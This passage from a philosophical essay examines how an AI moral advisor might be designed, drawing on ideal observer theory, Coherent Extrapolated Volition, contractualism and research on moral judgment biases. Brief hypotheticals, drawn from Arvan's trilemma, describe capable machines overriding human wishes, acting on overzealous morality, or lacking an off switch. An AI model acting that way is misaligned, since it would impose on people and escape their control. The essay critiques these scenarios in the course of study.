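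The fully informed Lonnie knows only a little more about a stomach complaint than the actual Lonnie does. Choosing between whole ways of life would require far more knowledge, and Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that no one could have all of it. For example, to compare every first kiss you might have, you would need to know what each would be like as a first kiss, but once you had experienced one, none of the others could be your first.

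Rosati (1995) raised a similar problem about character. Suppose someone is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness. To fully appreciate both lives, an advisor would need the sensibilities of each, and might then have no settled personality from which to prefer either. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) replied that she had shown only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

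Even if a fully informed self could exist, the actual person might have no reason to follow its advice. Norlin illustrates Rosati's objection with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her ideal self has to empathize with her friends to understand how this hurts them. If the actual woman has no empathy, she may not care what this more sensitive self would want her to do. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate lover would.

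Rosati thought that the ideal self's reactions could have authority if they addressed whatever had led the actual person to seek a better-informed view, even if the ideal self did not share all of that person's concerns. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis on Rosati's argument, adds that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. If the blunt friend would like to be kinder, the advice of a kinder self connects with something she cares about.

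Moral advice also differs from advice about well-being. It seems odd to say that something is good for a woman if it could never appeal to her, but her friends' feelings matter morally whether or not she cares about them. An advisor could therefore be right to tell her to be gentler with them even if she is indifferent to the reason. The advice would be correct, though not relevant to her in the sense of giving a reason she recognizes.

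Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, proposes that an ideal self should give only advice whose justification could be clear to the actual person, or at least to someone that person has good reason to trust. Otherwise the advice becomes "an imposition". He imagines an ideal self who converts to a religion when the facts permit the conversion but do not require it. The actual person would be unreasonable to convert merely because his ideal self wants him to. Like Rini's demand for intelligible reasons, this limit allows surprising advice, but it would also stop a moral advisor from imposing a demanding morality that the evidence does not support over the alternatives.

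Ben-Moshe would instead make the observer more human from the start. He draws on Adam Smith, who thought that people learn to judge themselves by seeing how others react to them. They discover that real bystanders are often biased or ill-informed, so they imagine one who is neither. This impartial spectator is familiar enough for people to know roughly how it would react, but it may inherit the prejudices of the society that produced it. A spectator imagined by slaveholders might treat every slaveholder fairly and ignore the slaves. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a second stage, in which the spectator must consider the perspective of everyone affected.

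### Why idealize at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what justifies consulting an idealized self. Replacing a watch's weak battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a watch with a weak battery could never be wrong. Enoch argues that theories like Railton's face the same difficulty. If a person's desires determine what is good for her, more information cannot make her desires more accurate, because there is no independent fact for them to match. The same difficulty applies to Firth's theory, in which the observer's reactions determine what is right.

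An obvious reply is that idealized desires give more plausible results, since nobody thinks that milk is good for Lonnie. Enoch answers that adjusting a theory until it gives the results we want does not explain why those results are correct. He grants that philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value are in a better position.

Sobel (2009) offers another justification. Someone who wants a thing because she misunderstands it does not, in an important sense, want that thing. Researchers who test which ice cream people like best might have them cleanse their palates and try the flavors in different orders. The researchers don't need to know the answer beforehand, but they do need to make sure that each person is reacting to the flavor and not to the toothpaste she used that morning. Information about Lonnie's options similarly helps him react to what drinking the milk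 would actually be like, and his desire counts only if it responds to that fact. Enoch rejected this defense in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

A moral advisor can avoid much of this dispute by treating the ideal judge's verdict as evidence of what is right, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do. Enoch's example then supports idealization, because a better-informed judge is more likely to be right, just as a watch with a fresh battery is more likely to show the correct time. But this assumes a moral truth independent of the judge, which many supporters of ideal observer theories hoped to avoid. Sobel's argument doesn't depend on such a truth, but it justifies only corrections that give a person a more accurate picture of her options. It would not justify making her impartial if she fully understands the options and still favors her brother.

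### The squash player

Even if we have settled what the ideal judge is like, copying what it would do can be a mistake. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson described a squash player who, right after a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. Michael Smith used the case in *Internal Reasons* (1995) to compare two ways of consulting an ideal self.

A calm and fully rational version of the player would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. If the actual player did the same, he would get close enough to lose his temper and hit his opponent. Smith concludes that the player should ask what his ideal self would advise him to do, given how angry he is. His ideal self would tell him to leave the court immediately. Railton's account of Lonnie has the same structure, since the fully informed Lonnie considers what the actual Lonnie should want in his condition.

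An advisor with no temper would therefore give this player dangerous advice if it reported only what it would do in his place. It has to predict how angry he will be, for how long, and what he is likely to do near his opponent. This is a strong reason for the advisor to model human moral psychology, but not to share it, because it can predict anger without being able to feel it.

Giubilini and Savulescu similarly propose connecting their advisor to sensors that monitor the user's body. They cite a study that linked low blood glucose to aggression in married couples. If the sensors detected low glucose, the advisor might suggest postponing a difficult conversation until after dinner.

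Adapting advice to a person's weaknesses can also let him off too easily. In an example by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, but if he agrees, he will never get around to writing the review. An advisor that predicts his behavior would tell him to decline so that someone else can review the book. Yet he is able to write the review, and his laziness seems a poor excuse for refusing. The advisor could tell him that he ought to accept and write the review, but that he should decline if he is not going to write it. The squash player may have less control over his anger than the professor has over his work, and an advisor would need to know how much control each has.

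### An ideal judge for everyone

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a collective version of idealization in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He meant it as a goal for an extremely powerful AI that would act on the world, not for an advisor people could ignore. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would then act on those wishes where they agree.

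Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without getting him the diamond, and he would accept box B as soon as someone showed him what was in the boxes. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. The distance is short in Fred's case, but after enough learning and reflection, people might want things that their present selves would find incomprehensible. Sobel and Rosati raised this problem for one person, and it also applies to humanity as a whole.

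The collective version also needs different people's wishes to agree, and they may not agree even after reflection. The philosopher Richard Brandt had already objected to Firth that two ideal observers might react differently to the same act. People start with different values, and correcting their factual errors can leave those values unchanged, as the death penalty studies suggest. Reflection could even drive people further apart, if each makes her views more consistent by giving up the beliefs she shared with the others. The order in which someone meets the arguments may also affect what she concludes. If so, there is no single answer to what she would think after reflection.

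Yudkowsky anticipated that people's extrapolated wishes might conflict, and wanted the AI to act only with strong agreement and to hold back where there was serious opposition. This keeps the AI from imposing a contested morality on people. But it would have to hold back on many of the questions people most disagree about, and it is hard to know in advance how many would remain.

Disagreement matters less for an advisor, because it does not have to choose one outcome for everyone. If well-informed and impartial people would still disagree about whether the sister should report her brother, the advisor can tell her so and explain why. Some may think she should first give him a chance to stop, and others may think he has no right to put strangers at risk while she waits.

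## Third view: build the advisor to think about morality as people do

The first two views both work only if the person has fairly settled values. A program can predict what the surgeon would say when rested only if he has a stable judgment behind his groggy one, and Giubilini and Savulescu's software needs principles that hold from one question to the next. Liu and colleagues argue that people rarely have such values, and that they instead rebuild their moral values in each situation from whatever stands out in it. If they are right, an advisor that applies a fixed list of values would go wrong even if the list was accurate when its user wrote it.

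An advisor might do better to judge case by case, using the same kind of thinking people use. Liu and colleagues' evidence makes a good starting case for this view, though they don't propose building such an advisor. They suspect that a system able to follow each person's shifting priorities in every situation would amount to artificial general intelligence, and they would rather try a narrow tool for doctors.

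### Values that change with the situation

Part of that evidence comes from research on how the brain assigns value to actions. One system attaches learned values directly to kinds of action. Another values an action by its expected outcome. Suppose a woman is planning a surprise party for a friend, who asks what she is doing on Saturday. She learned as a child that lying is bad, so a lie has a learned value of −4. She also expects this lie to delight her friend, which gives it an outcome value of +3. If the two systems have equal influence, the lie's overall value is −0.5 and she hesitates. If the outcome system has 70% of the influence, the overall value is +0.9 and she tells the lie.

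Liu and colleagues point out that the balance between the systems shifts with experience, time, incentives, goals and the difficulty of the task. The woman could therefore judge the same lie differently on two days without changing her mind about lying. They conclude that she is never free of these influences, so she could never enter her "true" values into the software.

Context also affects which features of a case people notice. Their willingness to permit a harm depends partly on whether someone caused it by acting or by failing to act, whether there was physical contact, and whether it would have happened anyway. Any mental picture of an event leaves something out, and Liu and colleagues think no objective standard makes one picture better than another. For example, a user may see favoring minority-owned businesses as correcting an injustice, while her advisor's built-in rule against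 racial discrimination forbids it.

Their third piece of evidence is an asymmetry between praise and blame. Blame depends heavily on whether someone caused a harm, whether he could control it, and how bad it was, while praise depends more on motive. A careless driver who kills a pedestrian gets a great deal of blame though he meant no harm, and a businessman who funds a hospital wing to impress his clients gets little praise though he has done a lot of good. Liu and colleagues cite research suggesting that blame serves to punish and praise serves to build relationships. Most people think the two work alike, or should, but if a user asked her advisor to make her praise and blame symmetrical, its advice might interfere with both functions.

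Liu and colleagues conclude that this variation is "a necessary and/or valuable feature of human cognition", but a feature can be necessary without being valuable. The human eye has a blind spot because of how the optic nerve leaves it, but there is no reason to build one into a camera. People do need to adjust their judgments when the situation changes, but the two-system research implies that their judgments also change when the situation stays the same. Liu and colleagues also note that people pay less attention to causes and intentions when they blame members of another group, which few people would defend on reflection.

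The asymmetry between praise and blame is a regular pattern, so it isn't evidence of unstable values. A fixed set of rules could include it by basing blame on harm and control, and praise on motive. The function of blame also doesn't determine who deserves it, since punishing an innocent man can serve the same function.

The third view is still right that an advisor can't learn someone's values from a single questionnaire. It would have to compare her judgments across many situations and find out which features of a situation change them. This is a reason to improve the first view's models by letting the weights depend on context, but it doesn't show that the advisor must think as she does.

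### Arvan's three kinds of machine

In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, Arvan (2022) considers three ways to build a machine with general intelligence that acts morally on its own: make it unlike us, make it like us but better, or make it like us. He argues that these form a trilemma because each has a serious problem.

A machine that doesn't think as we do follows moral rules without understanding them as we do. Programmers might tell it to satisfy human preferences except any preference for making others suffer, and define suffering as visible signs of severe distress, such as screaming and weeping. Because it lacks people's understanding that causing distress is sometimes justified, the machine might then free violent criminals, try to stop the Allies from fighting the Nazis, and prevent parents from sending a misbehaving child to his room. Arvan also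 counts Yudkowsky's proposal as unlike human moral thinking, because people don't ordinarily decide what to do by asking what humanity would want after long reflection.

Arvan objects to the obvious remedy of making the machine more like us while removing our failings, such as selfishness and weakness of will, because removing some failings can magnify others. His example is Thanos, the villain of the film *Avengers: Infinity War*, who kills half of all living things so that the rest can live sustainably. Thanos has a conscience and acts on it without restraint. He believes other people reject his plan only because they are partial to themselves and to those now alive. If a programmer removed partiality from a machine but left its concern for the greater good intact, the machine might reach the same conclusion as Thanos.

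Suppose, for example, that selfishness pulls a person's judgment 3 points too low on some scale and moral zeal pulls it 2 points too high. Her judgment is then 1 point too low. Removing only the selfishness leaves it 2 points too high, which doubles the error. Correcting both biases would solve the problem, but that requires knowing the correct point on the scale, and Arvan thinks we don't. People value both fairness, which is impartial, and loyalty, which isn't. They disagree about how much impartiality morality demands, so some could see a machine as a moral paragon while others see it as a fanatic.

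Arvan sees some grounds for optimism about a machine with a moral psychology like ours, because it might learn morality as children do, by watching others and responding to their reactions. But it would probably also be selfish and open to temptation, and it might be far more capable than any human. It would plausibly have conscious experiences and interests too, in which case we would owe it the kind of moral consideration we owe each other. An off switch would let us abuse the machine, but without one it could abuse us. Arvan is unsure whether anyone can solve this problem.

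His argument is about machines that act, and parts of it are weaker when the machine only advises. The first horn is much less dangerous, because a parent who is told never to send her son to his room can ignore the advice, although a frightened or exhausted parent might not. The third horn is also less serious, because weakness of will matters little in a system that only answers. Prejudice and sensitivity to wording would still spoil its advice. The question of moral consideration also remains, because what we owe a conscious being doesn't depend on whether it acts or advises.

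The concern about overcorrection applies almost fully to an advisor. Nobody would follow Thanos's advice, but smaller overcorrections are harder to notice. An advisor might tell the woman wondering whether to report her brother for drunk driving that her love for him is a bias to set aside. Many people would think this advice wrong, even though it sounds wise. An advisor with millions of users could give the same slightly zealous advice to all of them.

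### How people decide when to break a rule

Building an advisor that thinks as people do requires knowing how they think, and Arvan admits that the science is unsettled. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, one of the more detailed attempts to model a piece of moral thinking, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied how people decide whether someone may skip a line. They recruited 407 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 301 after attention checks. Each participant read scenarios set in a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6), and answered yes or no to whether the person in each scenario could go ahead without waiting.

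Their answers at the deli varied widely:

| Person who wants to skip the line | Wants to buy something? | Participants who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic who urgently needs sugar | yes | about 89% |
| Customer who dropped his soup spoon | no | about 85% |
| Customer who wants more tap water | no | about 56% |
| Customer with questions about a catering order | no | about 31% |
| Customer who wants another soda | yes | about 31% |
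| New customer who wants a sandwich | yes | about 21% |

If participants had followed a flat rule against cutting in line, few would have accepted it in any of the cases. Adding an exception for people who don't want to buy anything doesn't explain the results either, because most participants let the diabetic go first but made the catering customer wait.

Awad and colleagues suspected that people apply moral rules quickly and, when a rule seems not to fit, think more slowly about outcomes or about what everyone could agree to. For example, you may push someone out of the way of a train despite the rule against hitting people, because the outcome is better. You may also take some of a coworker's coffee despite the rule against stealing, if you know she would agree because she sometimes runs out herself. One way to test for agreement is universalization, asking what would happen if everyone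 felt free to do the same.

To look for these kinds of thinking, the researchers asked participants to rate how much better or worse off cutting in would make the first person in line, the middle one, the last one, the whole line together, and the person who cut. Participants also rated how likely the situation was to arise and how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut in. Answers to the last question, which measures universalization, had the strongest correlation with the verdicts. Ratings of the benefit to the person who cut in had almost no connection with them. These results come from comparing participants who judged the same scenario, however. Need clearly mattered across scenarios, since participants judged the diabetic more favorably than the customer who wanted a sandwich.

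Half the participants gave their ratings before their verdicts and half afterward. Thinking about the consequences first made no statistically significant difference to the verdicts in any scenario, but the test could have missed moderate effects. Acceptance of the catering customer differed by 14 percentage points between the two groups, and even that wasn't significant.

The researchers then built a model with three layers. The first holds the facts of the scenario, such as the place and the reason for cutting in. These facts determine the ratings in the second layer, and the ratings determine the verdict in the third. Some facts can also affect the verdict directly, which represents quick thinking by rule. Participants seem to have thought this way about the airport, because they judged cutting in there differently from cutting in at the deli or the bathroom, although most of their ratings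 did not differ by place.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), in a summary also titled *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, reported how well the model predicts individual answers. They split the data into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. The best version predicted 78.7% of answers correctly. They write that their model outperforms standard machine learning methods, but its only advantage over XGBoost, a widely used general-purpose method that also scored 78.7%, was faster training.

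The model's 78.7% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Going by the acceptance rates in the 2022 paper, always guessing the majority's answer to each scenario would be right about 72% of the time, so the model's account of how people think adds roughly seven points. XGBoost predicted just as well without any theory of moral thought, which makes accuracy weak evidence of a human-like process. The correlation with universalization may also have arisen because participants who had already decided that cutting in was wrong then rated its consequences as worse.

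### Imagined agreement as a design for AI

Two of the same researchers and their colleagues have turned this account of moral thinking into a proposal for AI. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from contractualism, the theory that people with different values should be treated as they would agree to be treated under fair conditions. Working out what everyone would agree to takes more time and information than any person or machine has, so people use shortcuts. Levine and colleagues think AI systems should too, choosing the shortcut to suit the case.

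The method that takes the most effort is to bring people together to negotiate, as citizens' assemblies do. Imagining the negotiation, which Levine (2024) calls a "virtual bargain", takes less. Universalization takes less still because it replaces the separate interests of the people involved with one question about everybody. Applying a rule that earlier agreements have settled takes the least. At the deli, "wait your turn" is good enough for the man who wants a sandwich, but the diabetic's case deserves more thought.

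Levine and colleagues offer a formula for choosing between the methods. Each method *m* leads to some arrangement, which gives each of the *n* people affected a gain Δ*u* compared with not cooperating. The system should pick the method with the highest expected value of

Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ − *C*(*m*)

where *C*(*m*) is the cost of using the method, including computation and the trouble of asking people what they want. Multiplying the gains favors balanced agreements. Gains of 4 and 4 give 16, whereas gains of 9 and 1 give only 9, even though they add up to more.

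Suppose two roommates are dividing the chores. A standard rule would give them gains of 3 and 4 and take 1 unit of effort, for a score of 3 × 4 − 1 = 11. Imagining a full negotiation would give them gains of 4 each but take 6 units of effort, for a score of 4 × 4 − 6 = 10, so the rule is better. If imagining the negotiation took only 3 units, it would score 13 and be worth the effort.

The formula has a technical flaw, however, because the choice of units can change which option wins. If the units are half the size, all the gains and costs double. The rule then scores 48 − 2 = 46 and the negotiation scores 64 − 12 = 52, so the negotiation now wins although nothing about the roommates has changed. This happens because the product of the gains grows faster than the cost, and by more when more people are involved. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to state the problem,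 and a version that put benefits and costs on the same scale would avoid this flaw.

The underlying idea still improves on Liu and colleagues' general defense of flexibility because it specifies when flexibility is useful. A person should change her way of thinking when the stakes change or when thinking takes more or less time or effort. It is sensible to send the sandwich buyer to the back of the line but stop to consider the diabetic. Turning the diabetic away because of a bad mood isn't sensible, and the proposal doesn't support an advisor that would do the same.

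It also shows that an advisor built on the third view needn't copy everything about human moral thinking. The advisor would use people's methods but aim for the agreement rational people would reach, not the verdicts people actually give. That avoids some inherited failings but not all, because a rule handed down from earlier bargains may contain the prejudices of whoever made them. The approach also depends on who counts as a party to the agreement. The shopper who wants eggs from free-roaming hens cares about animals that can't negotiate, and an agreement among shoppers, shops and farmers could leave the hens out.

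### Whether a machine can have moral authority

A system that reproduced human moral thinking perfectly would still fail as an advisor if good moral advice must come from someone who has lived a life. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that it must. He imagines Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do all they can, Zack will probably live another ten years in reduced health. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who argued all his life for doing the most good for the greatest number, though he often put his own family first. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do. Adam downloads an app that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethics experts would give, does what it suggests, and sleeps well that night.

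Sparrow thinks Adam has behaved foolishly, however accurate the app is. He compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate mortgage payments, and Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide how to fix his car. Neither of them is being shallow, because anyone competent could solve their problems for them, and if the advice is wrong, they can reasonably say that they weren't at fault. Adam can't hand over his decision in this way, because if he later regrets it, he will regret his own action rather than the app's calculation.

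Sparrow argues that advice about such a decision gets much of its weight from the person who gives it. The same sentence can be profound when a wise person says it and banal on a tea towel. We listen to someone who has faced a similar choice because her life shows that she understands what is at stake, and her face and voice help us tell whether she means it. A machine has no such life, and making its reasoning more human would not give it one.

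The best reply begins with what Sparrow concedes. He accepts that people can properly ask for moral advice, that explaining a theory or a new way to see a problem is equally valuable whoever does it, and that a machine could advise us as a book can. This concedes a lot, because much good advice consists of reasons that the listener can check for himself. Suppose the app pointed out that Adam's father, Zack, had put his family first whenever it mattered, and asked Adam whether Zack's books or his conduct better showed what he would want now. Adam could test that against what he remembers about his father. If the point is good, its force comes from how Zack lived, so the app doesn't need a life of its own to make it.

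Adam's real failing is that he obeyed without thinking, and he would have been just as shallow if he had obeyed a letter from the experts. An advisor that gives him reasons and lets him weigh them leaves the decision to him. Sparrow could answer that reasons from a machine tend to be "mere words" that move nobody, but we would need experiments to find out whether people act on such advice.

His objection still holds where Adam would have to take the advice on trust. If he asks what it is like to live with having let a parent die, the app can pass on what other people have said, but it can't speak from experience and would mislead him if it spoke as though it could. He would do better to put that question to someone who has made the choice.

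## How to tell an error in moral judgment from a value

On each of the three views, the advisor corrects some human judgments and leaves others alone, so its designers need a rule for deciding which influences on judgment to correct for. A rule that covers too few influences will let the advisor pass on people's mistakes, and one that covers too many will make it treat their values as mistakes.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count an influence on someone's judgment as an error if she would reject it on reflection. We can call this the own-standards test. They apply it to cancer patients who join early trials of new drugs, often with unrealistic hopes of benefit. If a patient would withdraw after learning how small her chance of improving is, her decision rested on an error, but if she would still take part, perhaps to help later patients, it didn't. We can apply the test without deciding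 whether joining is wise.

The test is easy to apply when nearly everyone agrees that an influence is irrelevant. It is harder when people disagree, and harder still when they approve of the influence in some situations but not others.

### Order and wording

Hardly anyone thinks a moral judgment should depend on which of two questions came first, or on whether a doctor talks about lives saved or lives lost, yet both affect people's answers. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same moral choice in positive or negative terms. When different people saw the two wordings, their average judgments differed by half a standard deviation, or by 0.22 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. With a difference of 0.22, a person who read one wording would give a higher rating than a person who read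 the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if wording had no effect.

If careful thought removed these effects, an advisor could ask people to think again. Some philosophers expected training to help, and their "expertise defense", described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, holds that studies of ordinary people are weak evidence about the intuitions of trained philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* by giving moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Order affected all three groups about equally.

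In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions that would weaken the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two cases in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone acts. In the Switch case, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other case was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

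Switch received an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Judgments of Push and Drop moved much less. The order therefore changed how many participants gave both cases the same rating:

| Participants and cases | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| All participants, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
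| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The ethicists seem to have done worse than other philosophers, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

The researchers asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases were no less affected by the order.

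Wording had an even larger effect. Participants read about a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people, and chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, and 32% chose it when the same options were described in terms of lives saved. One possible defense of this difference is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because experts should know that the numbers are exact. The effect also shrank in the second scenario participants saw, although its wording was just as open to that reading.

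Order and wording still count as foibles under the own-standards test because people would reject their influence, even if they can't resist it. These results, however, make it harder to find out what someone would judge without that influence. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest predicting what people would say if they had seen both versions of a question. But in the boxcar experiment, everyone whose two ratings were compared had seen both cases, and the order still mattered.

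Both cases trade one life for five, and people who saw Push first may have changed their view of Switch because they noticed this. That would be a good reason, but it is available in either order, so it can't explain why fewer people acted on it when Switch came first. An advisor could average the answers from the two orders, though the result might be a view that nobody holds. It could also tell the user that her answer probably depends on which case she saw first, and ask whether she sees a difference between them.

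### Harm by omission

People tend to judge harm less severely when someone allows it than when someone causes it. Psychologists call this omission bias and have also tested language models for it. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combined 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77, and the paper found some sign of publication bias. The effect was stronger for judgments of wrongness and blame than for decisions about what to do.

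Judging harm caused by acting as worse than harm caused by failing to act is much less clearly a bias than being swayed by order or wording. Suppose a disease kills 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine prevents it but kills 5 in every 10,000. Two parents refuse the vaccine. After going over the numbers, the first says that the thought of causing her child's death had distracted her from the greater danger. The second says that she understood the numbers all along, and that giving her child something fatal would be worse than failing to prevent an illness. By their own standards, only the first parent made an error.

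The second parent's view isn't an error just because it may have begun as a gut reaction. *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005) argues that people deliberately maintain moral rules even when those rules stem from automatic emotional reactions. An advisor would therefore have to find out which kind of parent it was advising, because correcting every parent for omission bias would be right for some and would overrule the values of others.

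Asking a person once whether a judgment fits her standards may not be enough, because her standards can shift too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study included cases such as snatching away a drowning person's life preserver and failing to offer him your own. They report that, among non-philosophers, the order of such cases affected whether people later endorsed a general principle distinguishing acts from omissions. The order had influenced both the judgments and the standards they would be tested against. An advisor would get better evidence by raising the question on several occasions and in different forms.

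### Partiality to family

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's list of biases includes favoritism toward oneself, one's family and one's friends. In a transplant surgeon, such favoritism is plainly a bias. He would be ashamed to learn that he had given a kidney to the patient he liked best, because his job requires him to ignore such feelings.

A mother who spends more on her own child than on a stranger's would not usually be ashamed of it. She may think a parent who felt no special concern for their own child would be a bad parent. By her own standards, her partiality is a value, so Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's test conflicts with their list. An advisor that removed her partiality would risk the kind of overcorrection Arvan describes.

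Designers could let the advisor treat partiality as an error only in roles that demand impartiality, such as surgeon, judge or teacher. They would still have to decide how much partiality is too much in other roles. A father may approve of favoring his daughter when he pays for music lessons, but be embarrassed to realize that he excused her for bullying a classmate. He objects to the amount of partiality in that judgment, not to partiality itself, and he may be unable to say how much would be right.

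The own-standards test can also be too lenient. A man who has thought about his prejudice against an ethnic group and still endorses it has made no error by this test. Learning the facts may change his mind if the prejudice rests on false beliefs. If it doesn't, an advisor needs some other standard by which to correct him.

### Why behavior alone cannot separate values from errors

An advisor that learns from people's choices might seem able to avoid these difficulties by gathering more data. But the same choice can come from quite different values. Suppose a charity shows a donor a photograph of one named child and tells her that the same gift could instead help three children whose names she doesn't know. She helps the named child. At least three accounts fit:

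| What helping the named child is worth to her | What helping the three is worth to her | How she chooses | What would serve her values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | She picks the option she values more | Helping the named child |
| 1 | 3 | She means to pick the option she values more, but the photograph makes the named child count five times over | Helping the three |
| −5 | −3 | She always picks the option she values less | Helping the three |

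The first donor values the named child more. The second values all the children equally but makes an error. The third pursues the opposite of her values. The choice itself doesn't rule out this third case, even though it sounds absurd.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what she values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behavior and includes all her biases. Her behavior in every possible situation is her policy, π. An account of her fits if

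*p*(*R*) = π

For any values *R* and any behavior π, some planner makes this equation true, namely one that ignores *R* and always produces π. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any values.

More observations would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking her would not help either, because her answers are also behavior. If the donor says that all children matter equally, she may be reporting what she values or saying what sounds respectable.

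When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. Suppose a full description of the donor's behavior takes a million characters. An account on which she values nothing and just behaves that way needs only a few characters more, as does one on which she values doing exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. A realistic account must also include details such as how strongly photographs sway her and whether names matter more when she is tired. These details probably make it longer, in which case a preference for simplicity would favor the two useless accounts.

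Preferring the simplest account does not rule out the third donor either. Her account is the first donor's with both the values and the way of choosing reversed, which adds very little code. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that realistic accounts are longer than useless ones, and program length also depends on the programming language. Their proof that the same behavior can fit any values does not depend on program length.

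An observer therefore has to add what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational behavior. One common assumption is that people usually choose what they value more, with random mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model that Freedman and colleagues used for kidney patients makes this assumption if we read its scores as values. The model excludes the third donor, but if the second donor helps a named child every time, it will represent her as valuing named children more, because it treats a consistent error as a value.

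We could separate the first two donors by making another assumption, that if someone sincerely says a detail should not matter, its effect on her choices is an error. The charity could then offer the donor the same choice without the name and photograph. If she switches to the three children and says that a photograph shouldn't decide who gets help, she is the second donor. The own-standards test relies on this assumption, since it gives a person's considered statements more authority than her choices. That seems reasonable, but it is a decision that data alone could not settle.

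Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other's values and errors, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and experiments in which people disagreed about which of two choices was rational. An advisor's assumptions could therefore suit one group of users better than another.

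### Discrediting an intuition by its origin

How someone reaches a decision can sometimes show what she wants when her behavior alone can't. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. If she called because she calculated that her cards were probably better, she wants the money. If she called because Bob's confidence convinced her that he would win, she wants to lose and flatter him. This works only if we know what each step in her thinking represents, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for a program.

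The psychologist Joshua Greene uses psychological evidence to argue that some moral intuitions deserve less trust than others. On his account, automatic emotional reactions tend to produce deontological judgments, such as refusing to push someone in front of a train even to save five people, while slower, conscious reasoning tends to produce consequentialist judgments, which favor the best overall outcome. He concludes that we should rely more on conscious reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar, because our automatic reactions did not develop to handle it. An advisor built on this argument would often correct people toward saving the greater number.

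Sunstein (2005), in *Moral heuristics*, reaches a related conclusion without brain science. He argues that people make moral judgments with rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes fail, so we should treat the resulting intuitions as possibly mistaken. He admits that moral errors are hard to demonstrate, because it is difficult to find judgments that feel right but that everyone would agree, after reflection, are wrong.

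Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, poses a dilemma for arguments like Greene's. If the argument is that deontological intuitions are emotional or evolved, that doesn't show they are wrong, and concern for the number of lives saved may have emotional and evolutionary roots too. If the argument is that these intuitions respond to something morally irrelevant, such as physical contact, it depends on the moral claim that contact is irrelevant, which brain scans can't establish. Greene (2010) replied in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, which he called a work in progress, and philosophers still disagree about how far the science supports his argument.

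The boxcar experiment suggests how psychology can help identify errors in moral judgment. Participants rated Push 5.3 on average and Drop 4.5, though the main difference is that the killer uses his hands in Push and a lever in Drop. When asked about the principle directly, about 60% of philosophers said that harming someone face to face is morally the same as harming them less personally. A philosopher who says this but judges pushing more harshly because of the contact is making an error by her own standards.

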